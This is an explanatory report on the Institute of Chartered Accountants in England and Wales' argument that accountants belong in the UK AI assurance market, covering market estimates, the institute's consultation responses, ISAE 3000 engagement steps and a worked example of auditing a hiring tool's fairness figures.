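# ICAEW's case that accountants and auditors belong in the UK AI assurance market

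## What is AI assurance, and why does ICAEW want a part in it?

AI assurance means assessing an artificial intelligence system, or how an organisation governs it, against stated requirements and reporting the result to people who need to rely on it. The UK market for this service is young but growing, and the government wants to turn the work into a profession. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) is one of the bodies seeking a place in the market. Since 2022 it has argued that its members' experience of independent checking, their code of ethics and the rules that bind them equip them to assess AI systems for others.

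Suppose a council buys a system that ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to contain error or fraud. Officers check the highest-ranked claims first, so those claimants may wait longer for their money. The supplier has told the council that the ranking is accurate and treats different groups of claimants alike. The benefits officers who will use the list every day need to know whether that is true, as do the councillors who answer for the spending and any regulator who asks whether the council is treating people lawfully. The claimants have the most at stake, but they did not choose the system and cannot inspect it.

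Even an honest supplier's word would not be enough for the buyers and users of an AI system. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government expert body, explains that they often have too little information or specialist knowledge to check what others tell them about a system. Few benefits departments, for example, employ anyone who can analyse a machine-learning model. The supplier also has less reason than claimants to look for mistakes, because a wrongly flagged claim may cost a claimant weeks of rent money and cost the supplier almost nothing.

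The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads UK policy on AI assurance and has since absorbed the CDEI, made a similar point in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), saying that assurers inside a company may have a different appetite for risk from the people who use its product. DSIT also drew on focus groups with a small sample of 35 members of the public, who felt that they could not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. This view has become policy. In a September 2025 press release, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, the government promised independent experts so that developers would not "mark their own homework".

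The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating. For the council, measuring might mean running the system on old claims with known outcomes and counting how often it wrongly flags claimants of different ages or ethnic groups. The assurer would also read the documents on how the supplier built the system and who can override it. Evaluating means comparing those findings with a benchmark, such as the largest gap in error rates between groups that the council will accept. Communicating means writing a report that the council can act on, and perhaps a shorter account for claimants.

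Assurance needs a benchmark. As the UK government put it, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance". An assurer who tells the council only that the system looks sound is giving an opinion. If the assurer reports that error rates stay within a published limit, another assurer can repeat the test and the council can compare products.

A good assessment can be unfavourable. The CDEI distinguished trust, which is whether people rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether they should. Assurance ought to prevent a council from relying on a bad ranking system, and also from rejecting a good one out of suspicion and losing its benefits.

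The supplier, the council or an outside firm could do this work. Third-party assurance is done by someone independent of those who build or use the system. Its drawback is that the assurer knows less about the system than its developers and depends on them for access. DSIT acknowledged that developers know most about how they made a system and where it is weak.

Accountants also use AI in their own work, for instance to search a company's ledgers for odd entries during an audit. This is separate from AI assurance, although ICAEW publishes on both, sometimes under similar headlines. Its GenAI Accelerator, which appears in ICAEW's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025*, is a set of eight courses that give finance professionals practice with tools such as ChatGPT. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) is about checking AI systems on behalf of others. Skill in using AI is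 poor evidence of skill in checking it. Learning to summarise contracts with a chatbot, for example, does not teach an auditor how to test whether a council's AI system ranks claims fairly.

### A professional body with two roles

ICAEW works under a Royal Charter of 1880. At the end of 2025 it had 173,804 members and 37,834 students working towards its qualification, the ACA, according to its annual report. Anyone in the UK may call themselves an accountant, but a chartered accountant has passed a professional body's examinations and accepts its code of ethics and its discipline.

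ICAEW both represents its members and regulates them. In its annual report, it describes itself as "a voice for the profession" with governments and regulators. Its Professional Standards Department monitors members and firms, under a Regulatory Board whose primary objective is to act in the public interest. ICAEW keeps this work separate from its other activities and, according to its *Who we are*, supervises more than 11,500 firms. It reports that the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees audit, and the Legal Services Board inspect the department. The double role matters to the case for accountants in AI assurance because, when ICAEW offers regulation as a reason to trust its members, it is recommending a service that it provides itself.

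The law reserves some kinds of work for people and firms with authorisation, and ICAEW can grant that authorisation in five areas:

- audit, meaning the examination of company accounts that the law requires
- local audit, which covers councils and other local public bodies
- investment business
- insolvency
- probate, the legal process of dealing with a dead person's estate

AI assurance is not on the list, so nobody needs ICAEW's permission to assess the council's ranking system. A chartered accountant doing the job has no legal advantage over a software tester or a lawyer. ICAEW investigates complaints against its members and holds them to its professional standards, so its discipline would still apply to the accountant but not to the tester.

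ICAEW would need a decision by government or Parliament to gain a statutory role in AI assurance, however well qualified accountants might be. Separate statutes gave it its powers over audit, insolvency and investment business, as Charles Streeten recounts in *Accountants and regulation of legal services*. When it applied to regulate legal services beyond probate, the Legal Services Board recommended approval, but the Lord Chancellor refused. ICAEW challenged the refusal in court and lost in 2019.

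### The comparison with accountancy

Without a legal claim to the work, ICAEW has to rely on the resemblance between AI assurance and what accountants already do. It did not invent that comparison. In its 2021 roadmap the CDEI traced assurance as a service back to the accounting profession and judged that accountants had set out the requirements for a robust process most clearly. It listed five elements from their practice, all of which fit the council's purchase:

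| Element | In the council's case |
|---|---|
| A relationship between three parties | The supplier answers for the system, the assurer examines it and the council relies on the result |
| An appropriate subject matter | The accuracy and fairness of the ranking |
| Suitable criteria | The error rates that the council will accept |
| Sufficient and appropriate evidence | Test results and records of how the supplier built the system |
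| A conclusion | The assurer's report |

This only partly supports ICAEW's case. The CDEI took the structure of an engagement from accountancy but did not propose that accountants carry it out. It found similar roles and institutions in cyber security and product safety, and noted that some fields test performance directly while others review processes. An engineer could fill the assurer's role in the table as well as an accountant could. Three years later DSIT again cited accountancy as a model, this time for its training and minimum standards, but also named cyber security and medicine.

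### The size of the market

DSIT estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK. Only 84 specialised in it. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The 524 firms employed about 12,572 people on this work and generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), which is roughly sales minus spending on goods and services from other firms. ICAEW repeated the figure in March 2025 but called it "revenues". Sales would normally be higher than GVA, so the mistake does not exaggerate the size of the market.

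However, the £1.01 billion covers much more than independent checking. Developers are the largest group of suppliers, and DSIT included consultancy, training and software tools alongside assessments. Some of this market is advice under the government's own distinction between advice and assurance. DSIT acknowledged in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), usually called the Roadmap, that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market. It also gave a figure of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms, without explaining how this relates to the 524. Presumably most of the others have their headquarters abroad.

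Accountancy firms would most naturally count as diversified suppliers. DSIT found that specialists and AI developers employed 96% of the workforce. The 215 diversified and in-house firms together employed the remaining 500 or so people, an average of two to three each. A few large practices may have had far bigger teams, but accountants clearly did not dominate the field in 2024, and most of the opportunity for ICAEW's members lay in the future.

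Government estimates of the market's future size differ widely. ICAEW wrote in March 2025 that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. Six months later, DSIT's Roadmap put the figure at £18.8 billion. Both are estimates of yearly GVA in 2035, but they rest on different assumptions.

DSIT's economists describe the lower one in Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* as the result if the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its present barriers remain. The barriers they list include poor information, uncertainty about the AI market, and the fact that assurance benefits people who do not pay for it. The council's claimants, for example, gain from a careful check of the ranking system, but the council or the supplier has to buy it.

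For the higher figure, £18.8 billion, DSIT assumed that the UK addresses the "barriers to widespread AI adoption", which are obstacles to using AI in general and not only to selling assurance. Demand for assurance rises as councils and companies buy more AI systems, because there are more systems to check. DSIT published no workings for the figure in the Roadmap, so readers cannot tell how much extra adoption DSIT assumed. The Roadmap projects a market of "over" £18.8 billion, but ministers told Parliament on the same day, in *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), that it could be worth "as much as" that sum.

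From a base of £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow by between 18% and 19% a year for eleven years to reach the lower figure, and by about 30% a year to reach the higher one. The lower figure is the safer guide because it extends past growth, though five years is a short record for a market this new. The higher figure is better read as what the government hopes for.

Demand for AI assurance was also uncertain. In ICAEW's own article, Tim Gordon of the consultancy Best Practice AI said that more assurers were probably still working out what to do about AI tools than were assuring them. He added that companies could still get insurance without AI assurance. Company audit, by contrast, has a dependable market because the law requires it. Gordon expected assurance work to increase once sectors such as healthcare and financial services had their own AI rules.

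ICAEW represents people who could sell AI assurance, and in the same article it called the market's potential "a considerable opportunity" for accountants. The institute itself also depends on people finding its membership worth paying for. Fees and subscriptions brought in £65.3 million of its £149.1 million operating income in 2025, according to its accounts. Membership will gain value if buyers of AI assurance come to look for a chartered accountant, but if they look for another body's credential, ICAEW's members will have to earn a second qualification or compete without one.

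## What has ICAEW argued, and how has its case changed since 2022?

ICAEW has made its case piecemeal, in three responses to government consultations and in a series of articles and comments. The fullest version is in ICAEW's *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), which answered a DSIT consultation on how the UK should regulate AI. Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. Chartered accountants have worked in governance, audit, risk management and assurance for decades, and have taken that experience into newer subjects such as sustainability and technology.
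2. They must follow a code of ethics that covers integrity, competence, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
3. Their professional body checks that they are qualified, requires them to stay competent, and disciplines those who fall short.
4. The skills they already use to assess other things carry over to AI.

ICAEW concludes that accountants are well placed to help manage AI risks and assess AI systems, and that the institute should have a role in certifying this work.

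ICAEW made all of these points itself, but it argued some more directly than others. It brought up the code of ethics mainly to criticise the government's draft principles for AI, which covered fairness but not integrity or conflicts of interest. It mentioned its disciplinary powers only in the standard description of ICAEW at the front of the response, not in the argument. In its one sentence on skills, it wrote that members were "already performing outcomes-based assessments" and that these skills "can be readily extended to AI", but it did not describe the assessments. The whole case depends on this claim about skills, because a long record of auditing accounts and a strict code of ethics would not help the council if its accountant could not tell a fair ranking system from an unfair one.

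### From a passing remark to a bid for a role

In September 2022 ICAEW said much less about assurance. *Establishing a Pro-Innovation Approach to Regulating AI* (2022), its response to an earlier call for evidence, dealt mostly with whether existing regulators had the staff and skills to oversee AI. In a paragraph on managing risk, ICAEW said that practices such as service auditor reports could be "directly adopted and tailored for AI". A service auditor report is an independent report on a supplier's controls, written for customers who depend on those controls. A council might already get one from the company that runs its payroll, and could ask the supplier of its ranking system for something similar. ICAEW did not say how much tailoring that would take, and it did not ask for a role for accountants.

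ICAEW warned that regulators would have to check the skills of firms offering AI assurance. For accountancy firms, that regulator would often be ICAEW itself. In its 2023 response, ICAEW acknowledged that its regulatory team would need support to acquire AI skills, including technical knowledge of how to keep AI models secure.

Between the two responses, ICAEW held a round table with accountants, computing specialists, lawyers, regulators and others, and reported the discussion anonymously in *The necessary foundations for good AI assurance* (2023). The participants spoke for themselves, and their views were cautious. A risk-advisory partner was nervous about the lack of clear standards for work that auditors would soon have to do. Firms were already testing AI systems, but nobody was yet checking one for resilience and bias over its whole life. A lawyer said the existing standards focused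 on outcomes and gave specialists little technical guidance on how to achieve them.

The participants also described problems of scale. A manager from a software company said the company had 64 algorithms under audit and could not cope with many more. Another, from one of the four largest accountancy firms, said that banks used thousands of AI models and typically ran extra tests on those with a significant effect on profit or cash. That filter may suit a bank, but a council that copied it could easily overlook its ranking system, because a wrong flag mostly harms the claimant.

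The round table also did not settle who should certify AI specialists. Accountancy bodies could add AI to their existing certificates or create new qualifications. One partner feared that too many routes would leave buyers unable to tell a good certificate from a poor one, as had happened in cyber security. Participants agreed only that a general certificate might suit every sector, with people learning the specifics of healthcare or banking on the job.

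ICAEW published that account seven weeks before it told the government that its members' skills could be "readily extended". The two statements are compatible, since people can bring useful skills to a field without settled standards. But if nobody was yet assuring AI systems from end to end, ICAEW had little practical experience to support the word "readily".

The June 2023 response was also the first of the three in which ICAEW sought a place for itself. ICAEW wrote that organisations like itself "should play a key role" in the central function that DSIT was planning for monitoring AI risks across the economy, and it named the Institute of Risk Management, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute as partners. It also offered to be part of the body that would design and oversee AI certification and turn the work into a profession, with the British Computer Society and the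 Turing Institute as partners. It did not ask the government to reserve AI assurance for chartered accountants.

ICAEW evidently wanted the role but was not campaigning for it. Its bid took up three of the response's 78 numbered paragraphs. When ICAEW (2023) announced the response on its website eight days later, it wrote about the need for clearer rules and left the bid out.

### The certification scheme

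ICAEW wrote more about the scheme it wanted the government to set up. An independent body would set requirements based on the government's AI principles and relevant standards, and would issue certificates of practice to assessors. ICAEW's suggested models were PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments, and Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic cyber security.

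The amount of checking would depend on the risk. An organisation would fill in a questionnaire about itself, its type of AI and how it used that AI. Low-risk uses would need only a self-assessment, and the highest-risk uses would need independent verification. A council that used AI to read supplier invoices could probably assess itself. If it also used AI to rank benefit claims, an outside assessor would presumably have to examine that use because it affects people's income. Products and organisations that passed could display a kitemark, and ICAEW wanted the government to teach the public what the mark meant.

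ICAEW wanted the scheme to be voluntary, although it warned in the same response that busy organisations put mandatory work ahead of voluntary work. It looked to customers to press suppliers to get certified. If the council bought only from certified suppliers, its supplier would need a certificate and would in turn expect one from the company that built the underlying model. This could work where buyers are large or act together, but a small council with few suppliers to choose from would find it hard to insist on certification.

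ICAEW argued firmly that independent bodies should lead in writing the requirements and consult large technology companies, because otherwise those companies would be "defining the marking scheme against which they will be assessed". Accountants would have a different interest in the rules, because their professional body would be helping to design a scheme under which its members could sell assessments. It might be tempted to ask for more outside checking than the risk justified, though sharing the work with other bodies, as ICAEW proposed, would limit that temptation.

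### A questionnaire without evidence

ICAEW's next response, *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), shows a weakness in the scheme, although ICAEW did not draw the connection. AI Management Essentials was a questionnaire DSIT had drafted to help small and medium-sized businesses judge how well they managed AI. DSIT was considering whether to make suppliers complete it before selling AI to the government.

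ICAEW supported the idea of a tool for small firms but thought that this one would prove little about a supplier. Most questions asked for a yes or no without requiring evidence, so a firm could tick "yes" throughout whether or not it had the processes described. Even an honest firm might not know which documents to ask its own suppliers for, and the ones it collected could give it "a false sense of assurance". ICAEW wrote that certification might work better if the government wanted suppliers to show that they managed AI responsibly.

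The same objection applies to the 2023 scheme, in which an organisation would first answer questions about itself, and its answers would determine whether an independent assessor examined the system. A supplier that understated how much its ranking affected claimants could be left to assess its own system. Somebody would need to check the risk rating as well as the system, at least for a sample of firms.

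ICAEW also questioned how many firms the questionnaire would reach. It cited a DSIT survey that found only a tenth of organisations had heard of Cyber Essentials after ten years, and the share was even lower among small firms. Cyber Essentials was one of the two schemes ICAEW had held up as models in 2023. ICAEW now suggested that insurers could encourage firms to get certified, as they had with Cyber Essentials.

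On assurance itself, ICAEW returned to its 2022 idea. Suppliers could give customers independent Service Organisation Controls (SOC) reports on how they manage AI, instead of answering each customer's questions separately. This would save work for both sides and create business for assurers. The council could learn from such a report whether the supplier tested its system for bias and kept proper records, but not necessarily whether the ranking was fair to the council's own claimants.

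In this response, ICAEW proposed a more modest role for accountants. It said its members advise more than three million UK businesses and could help small firms complete the questionnaire and manage AI better. That is advice, and an accountant who had helped a supplier write its answers would be badly placed to verify them for the council afterwards. ICAEW did not repeat its request for a place in the body overseeing certification, although DSIT had not asked about that this time.

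### The first conference

In March 2025 ICAEW wrote that accountants "could have a critical role to play" in AI assurance, and on 19 May it held its first conference on the subject at Chartered Accountants' Hall in London. The speakers came from government, universities, technology companies, standards bodies and accountancy firms. One session was for accountants who wanted to enter the market. For that session, the programme, *AI Assurance Conference*, described accounting firms as "already becoming key players". DSIT's survey from six months earlier does not support this, at least in numbers of staff, since specialists and AI developers employed nearly all of the workforce.

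Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who leads its work on algorithm and AI assurance, gave the most direct support for the idea that accountants' methods carry over. In ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), he said that "a huge amount of what has already been built can be leveraged", meaning the profession's global standards and its rules on quality control, ethics and independence. But he also said that finance had had more than 200 years to develop its approach to assurance and that AI was much less settled. In ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025), Franki Hackett of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton argued that assurers need professional scepticism, the auditor's habit of looking for evidence against a claim as well as for it. She said that what matters is how a customer has set up the model in its own business, but that the customer may feel safe because it follows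 a security standard and buys from Microsoft.

Cankett and Hackett know the work, but they belong to firms that stand to profit from it, and neither was speaking for ICAEW. Other speakers were less encouraging for accountants. On the skills panel, which ICAEW reported in *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), the American governance specialist Cari Miller called AI assurance a "team sport" for data scientists, lawyers and others.

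The conference's case studies are more informative because they concerned checks that companies had already bought or carried out. According to ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* (2025), the consumer goods company Unilever had gone from about 50 AI systems to hundreds in two years. It rated each system red, amber or green for reputational, safety and financial risks, and used Holistic AI, a specialist in AI governance, for an impartial view. Holistic AI also assessed the algorithms of MindBridge, which sells AI tools to auditors, for bias, privacy and robustness, among other things. ICAEW said that Unilever's programme was "not directly analogous" to the assurance that auditors would provide. Even so, both companies chose a technology specialist to examine their AI, including MindBridge, whose customers were auditors. Two companies are too few to describe a market, but accountants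 would have to win this kind of work from firms that already do it.

### Mallowah's qualification

In September 2025 the government published its Roadmap for third-party AI assurance. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy and a chartered accountant who used to audit technology, gave the institute's reaction in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). She welcomed the government's attention to the independence, competence and ethics of assurers, which she said matched the principles in ICAEW's code. This linked the code to the choice of assurer more closely than ICAEW had in 2023.

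She was more guarded about methods. She said existing standards such as ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, "can be applied to AI Assurance". But she said there was "a debate to be had" about how far that was sufficient and what further guidance or standards assurers might need. An accountant could therefore provide assurance on the council's ranking system under ISAE 3000 today, but two accountants following the standard might not run comparable tests or reach the same conclusion.

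### Events and guidance in 2026

ICAEW's article *Prepare for 2026* (2026), based on the views of Alex Russell, its head of audit and assurance strategy, describes "enormous opportunities" for the profession in checking that AI models, systems and governance frameworks are fit for purpose. Russell also warned that misuse of AI could be the next big threat to the profession's reputation. A firm embarrassed by its own use of AI would struggle to persuade others to trust its opinion of another organisation's AI.

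During the year ICAEW also joined DSIT, the Office for Statistics Regulation and the group Validate AI in organising a forum at Imperial College London. Ralton reported in *AI Assurance Forum explores practical approaches to third-party AI assurance* that people from business, government, universities and learned societies used short design exercises to sketch assurance services for AI in healthcare, mental health, taxation and insurance. Mark Kennedy, the Imperial professor who hosted the event, compared the aim to assuring the reliability of financial statements. The comparison helps ICAEW because it came from someone outside accountancy, at an event run with the government. But Ralton reported no finished design, so the forum is better evidence of ICAEW's standing with officials than of whether accountants' methods work on AI.

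ICAEW appears to have written little about AI assurance in the second half of 2026. Of the 50 articles on AI that it listed between 3 July and 16 November, seven have Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the title and only one has the word "assurance". In that article, *2026 six months in* (2026), the word refers to assurance of companies' sustainability information, and Russell discussed AI only as a tool for auditors. None of the 50 consultation responses that ICAEW listed from May to October 2026 was about AI, and most concerned tax.

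Another item on the list of articles, ICAEW's *AI governance* (2026), does bear on AI assurance. It sets out ten questions for organisations that are starting to use AI, and its stated purposes include laying foundations for "future independent AI assurance". Six questions are for every organisation and four are for those with higher-risk systems. The council would have to say who is accountable for the ranking system, whether it logs the cases in which officers override it, and whether anyone has tested the data for bias. Those answers would help an assurer, but the guidance sets no pass mark, so an assurer could not use it as a benchmark.

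### Has the claim become weaker?

ICAEW's wording suggests that it kept its claim about accountants' skills but added a doubt about whether their standards are enough. In 2023 it said the skills could be "readily extended", and by late 2025 it was saying that existing standards could be applied but might not be enough. This interpretation rests on a few sentences, and ICAEW has not announced a change of mind. The two statements also concern different things, since members might have the right skills while the standards they work to have gaps. ICAEW had already expressed some caution in 2022, when it said that service auditor reports would need tailoring.

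ICAEW's commercial hopes did not shrink in the same way, as its reference to "enormous opportunities" in January 2026 shows, but its request for an official role faded. After 2023 it put more effort into bringing people together than into asking the government for a position. Meanwhile BCS, the British Computer Society, which ICAEW had named as a partner in certification, came to chair the consortium now working on the future of the profession for DSIT.

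The added doubt about standards fits what has happened in sustainability, ICAEW's example of accountants applying their skills to a new subject. Long experience of assurance was not enough there. The UK now has a dedicated sustainability assurance standard, ISSA (UK) 5000, which formally takes effect from December 2026, and Russell expected the Financial Reporting Council to open a voluntary register of sustainability assurers. In June 2026 ICAEW published a guide for companies buying the service. If AI follows the same course, accountants will need much more than experience, including new standards and guidance, before their skills extend to it, and it will seem inaccurate to say that they extend "readily".

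## Do an auditor's methods and skills work on AI systems?

One way to test ICAEW's claim about skills is to follow an engagement under ISAE 3000 from start to finish. The UK version of the standard is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2020). The FRC's examples of suitable subjects include sustainability reports and value for money. The FRC requires the standard only for engagements it specifies, so an accountant assessing the council's ranking system would normally use it by choice.

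### The steps of an engagement

An engagement involves at least the three parties the CDEI described, which here are the supplier, the accountant and the council. The FRC's requirements mainly concern cases in which someone else, often the supplier, measures the system and the accountant checks the result. Accountants can also measure the system themselves, but that takes more technical skill, because working out how to measure a ranking system's errors is harder than checking someone else's figures.

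Before accepting the work, the accountant has to settle whether the subject is how the system behaves or how the supplier manages it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal rules for AI systems, distinguishes an ISAE 3000 engagement, which can examine whether a particular system keeps to its mandate, from certification of a company's AI management, which gives evidence about the company's processes. The council mainly needs to know how the system behaves.

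The accountant also needs suitable criteria for judging the system. The FRC lists five qualities. For the council, they would mean that the criteria:

- help it decide whether to use the system (relevance)
- leave out nothing that could change its decision, such as errors affecting a small group of claimants (completeness)
- lead different assurers to reasonably consistent results (reliability)
- do not tilt the result in anyone's favour (neutrality)
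- make sense to the councillors and officers who read the report (understandability)

"The system treats claimants fairly" would be too vague a criterion, but a limit of two percentage points on the difference between age groups' rates of wrongful flags might be suitable. Without suitable criteria, or a reasonable expectation of getting the evidence, the accountant generally cannot accept the job as an assurance engagement.

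The accountant can gather evidence by inspecting records, watching people work, getting confirmation from outsiders, repeating calculations, rerunning procedures, looking for odd patterns in the figures and asking questions, though asking is rarely enough on its own. The accountant must get written statements from the supplier's managers, but cannot rely on those alone. The FRC also requires professional scepticism throughout.

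The engagement ends with a written conclusion that gives one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to state an opinion, for example that the system met the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less testing and reports only whether anything "has come to our attention" to suggest that it did not. The system is held to the same standard in both cases, but the accountant is more likely to miss a failure when giving limited assurance.

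### Reports on a supplier's controls

In a service auditor report, the auditor applies these steps to a supplier's controls, which are its procedures for preventing or catching mistakes. The supplier of the ranking system might set itself the objective of testing every new version for bias before release. Its control could be to have a second engineer sign the test results. The auditor would pick a sample of releases and check for the signatures.

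ISAE 3402, the international standard for these reports, appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). A "type 1" report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A "type 2" report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, so the council would learn much more from it.

ISAE 3402 applies only to controls that affect customers' financial reporting, so an auditor would have to use ISAE 3000 for most controls against bias. Firms can extend the guidance in ICAEW's *Assurance reports on internal controls of service organisations available to third parties* (2020) to other activities if they can identify appropriate control objectives. For AI, writing those objectives would be most of the "tailoring" that ICAEW mentioned in 2022.

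Such a report can have large gaps. The supplier may leave out the controls of the company that built the underlying model. It may also assume that the council has its own controls, such as officers who review each flagged claim before delaying a payment. Some customers cannot easily get the report, as ICAEW's *Access to controls reports* acknowledges.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an employer buys a tool that shortlists job applicants. The supplier promises that the shortlisting rate for either of two groups will be at least 0.80 times the rate for the other. In one quarter, 1,000 people from each group apply, and the tool shortlists 300 from group A and 210 from group B. The rates are 30% and 21%, so group B's rate is 0.70 times group A's. To meet the minimum, the tool would have had to shortlist at least 240 people from group B.

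The supplier, however, reports a ratio of 0.82. It left out 150 applicants from group B because their forms were incomplete, but kept the incomplete forms from group A. None of the 150 had been shortlisted, so leaving them out raises group B's rate to 210 out of 850, or 24.7%.

An accountant could uncover this with ordinary audit methods. They would trace a sample of applications from the employer's records to the supplier's data, find that some were missing, and repeat the calculation with everyone included. They would also test controls to find out who could remove applicants from the data or change the score needed for the shortlist. If managers said that the tool could not score incomplete forms, a sceptical accountant would ask how it had scored the incomplete forms from group A. The accountant would conclude that the supplier's figure was materially wrong, without needing to know how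 the model worked.

Other parts of the job need different expertise. Suppose the employer also knows which applicants were suitable for the job:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B's rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Shortlisted | 300 (30%) | 210 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Suitable applicants | 400 | 280 | |
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 240 (60%) | 168 (60%) | 1.00 |

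The tool fails if fairness means shortlisting the two groups at similar rates, but passes if it means giving suitable people from each group the same chance. An accountant can calculate both ratios, but choosing between the two definitions takes knowledge of employment law, hiring and statistics, and the employer may also have to make a value judgement.

The test data may also be skewed. If "suitable" means that past managers rated similar people highly, and those managers undervalued group B, then group B had more than 280 suitable applicants and the equal rates in the last row are misleading. Someone who knows how the employer has recruited would have to judge whether those managers were biased.

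The 0.70 is exact for the quarter, but the employer may want to know how the tool treats applicants in general. For that purpose, the 2,000 applicants are a sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. A tool that met the minimum in the long run could have produced this result by chance.

Finally, if the supplier updates the model a month later, an accountant can check that somebody tested and approved the update. But to find out whether the new model still behaves like the old one, someone has to design a new test, which requires understanding what the update could have changed.

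### Where AI differs from company accounts

AI has no standards as settled as those in accounting. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) found a lack of robust metrics, standards and competencies for auditing AI, and existing frameworks that differ in scope and method. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, compared AI auditing with traditional audit. More than half of the documents it reviewed did not specify who the auditor was, and together the documents described more than 28 approaches to checking 33 different qualities. The review concluded that these audits were closer to evaluations than to formal audits. However, over 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals, so it is better evidence about research than about what firms do for paying clients.

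Germany has gone further in settling criteria. Its auditors have had a standard for AI systems, IDW PS 861, since 2023, and the resulting reports are based on ISAE 3000, according to the audit firm Rödl's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861*. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has also published a *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, with criteria including robustness, performance, data quality and bias. These add to the BSI's general criteria for cloud security, which independent auditors already report on using ISAE 3000 (Rödl, 2025). In the United States, KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the criteria for service auditor reports to cover AI. Accountants can therefore work on AI once someone has written criteria, although a general catalogue will not specify which measure of fairness an employer should use.

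Varying outputs are a problem for an auditor who expects a repeated calculation to give the same answer. A hiring tool built on a language model may score one application differently on two runs. The accountant could run each application 20 times and count how many people move on or off the shortlist. Under ISAE 3000, the criteria can allow a rate of error. In one of the FRC's examples, the criteria allow 10% and a test finds 9%, so close to the limit that the accountant may need to do more work. A statistician should help decide how many runs are enough, and the employer should help decide how much variation is acceptable.

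AI systems can also change soon after an assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, and warned that a finding could become misleading within days or weeks. Even if the model stays the same, a new filter, data source or set of instructions can alter what the system does. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant who reports on a process gives no conclusion about whether it will keep working. Brundage and colleagues suggested that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on and withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer hold, with automated monitoring between full reviews.

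That would be a change for accountants, who are used to reporting once a year. MindBridge has an annual audit of its algorithms, and its technology chief, Rachel Kirkham, told the ICAEW conference in 2025 that the company now goes through the same process when building new models. At the same session Frank De Jonghe, a partner at the accountancy firm EY, pointed out that AI systems produce log files from which companies can build audit trails. An accountant could use the logs to find out which version of the hiring tool scored each applicant, and therefore which results an earlier report covers.

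Access may be a harder problem. The employer's supplier may rent its model from a larger company and be unable to show anyone how it works. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, partly modelled on the limited and reasonable levels in other industries. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks, and the auditor mostly tests the system from outside. At the next level it takes months and includes internal records and staff interviews. They judged that the top two levels, which are meant to deal with deliberate deception by the company, were not yet feasible. Their proposal concerns a few very large developers, and a small hiring tool should be easier to examine. For some systems, though, even a skilled auditor may be unable to get enough evidence. The FRC does not accept a lack of evidence for reasonable assurance as a reason to switch to limited assurance.

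### What users may read into a report

Readers who see that an accountant has approved one aspect of an AI system may assume the system is safe. Auditors have long faced the same problem with company accounts, where readers may take a clean opinion to mean the business is sound. The risk is greater with AI because most readers have never seen an AI assurance report and do not know what one usually covers.

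METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) shows how narrow an auditor's report can be. The auditor reported on whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had properly described one of its software platforms and designed suitable controls for it as of 1 August 2025. The report therefore gives no assurance that the controls worked afterwards or that METR's evaluations of AI models are accurate, though a careless reader could easily think it does.

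A supplier's statement can be true and still mislead an employer. Suppose the supplier of the hiring tool had correctly reported a ratio of 0.70 and admitted that this was below the minimum. If the contract required the accountant to give an opinion on the supplier's statement, the accountant would reach an unqualified conclusion under the FRC's rules, because the statement was accurate. The accountant would have to add a paragraph drawing attention to the failure, but an employer who looked only for the word "unqualified" might think the tool had passed.

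The FRC reduces this risk by requiring the report to identify the criteria, the level of assurance and the work done. An accountant may not give a conclusion by symbol alone, so if the kitemark ICAEW proposed in 2023 stood for an ISAE 3000 engagement, it would need a written report behind it. These rules help only people who read the report. Commercial pressure could also make reports less careful. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, American accountants warned that vendors promising quicker and cheaper reports on controls were threatening the service's credibility.

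### Which skills does an assurer need?

Cari Miller, the governance specialist on the skills panel at ICAEW's 2025 conference, divided AI assurance into three areas. Oversight covers an organisation's policies for AI and how it carries them out. Performance covers the system's accuracy and robustness, and usually involves a lot of mathematics. Design covers how data flows through the system and where there are gaps.

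Accountants are strongest in oversight, because they routinely test whether people follow procedures. They can do part of the design work too, since tracing an applicant's data through a hiring tool resembles tracing an invoice through a ledger. They are weakest on performance, and Miller said people working on it needed to be data scientists. She did not assume that accountants would do the rest, and suggested an industrial-organisational psychologist for governance work.

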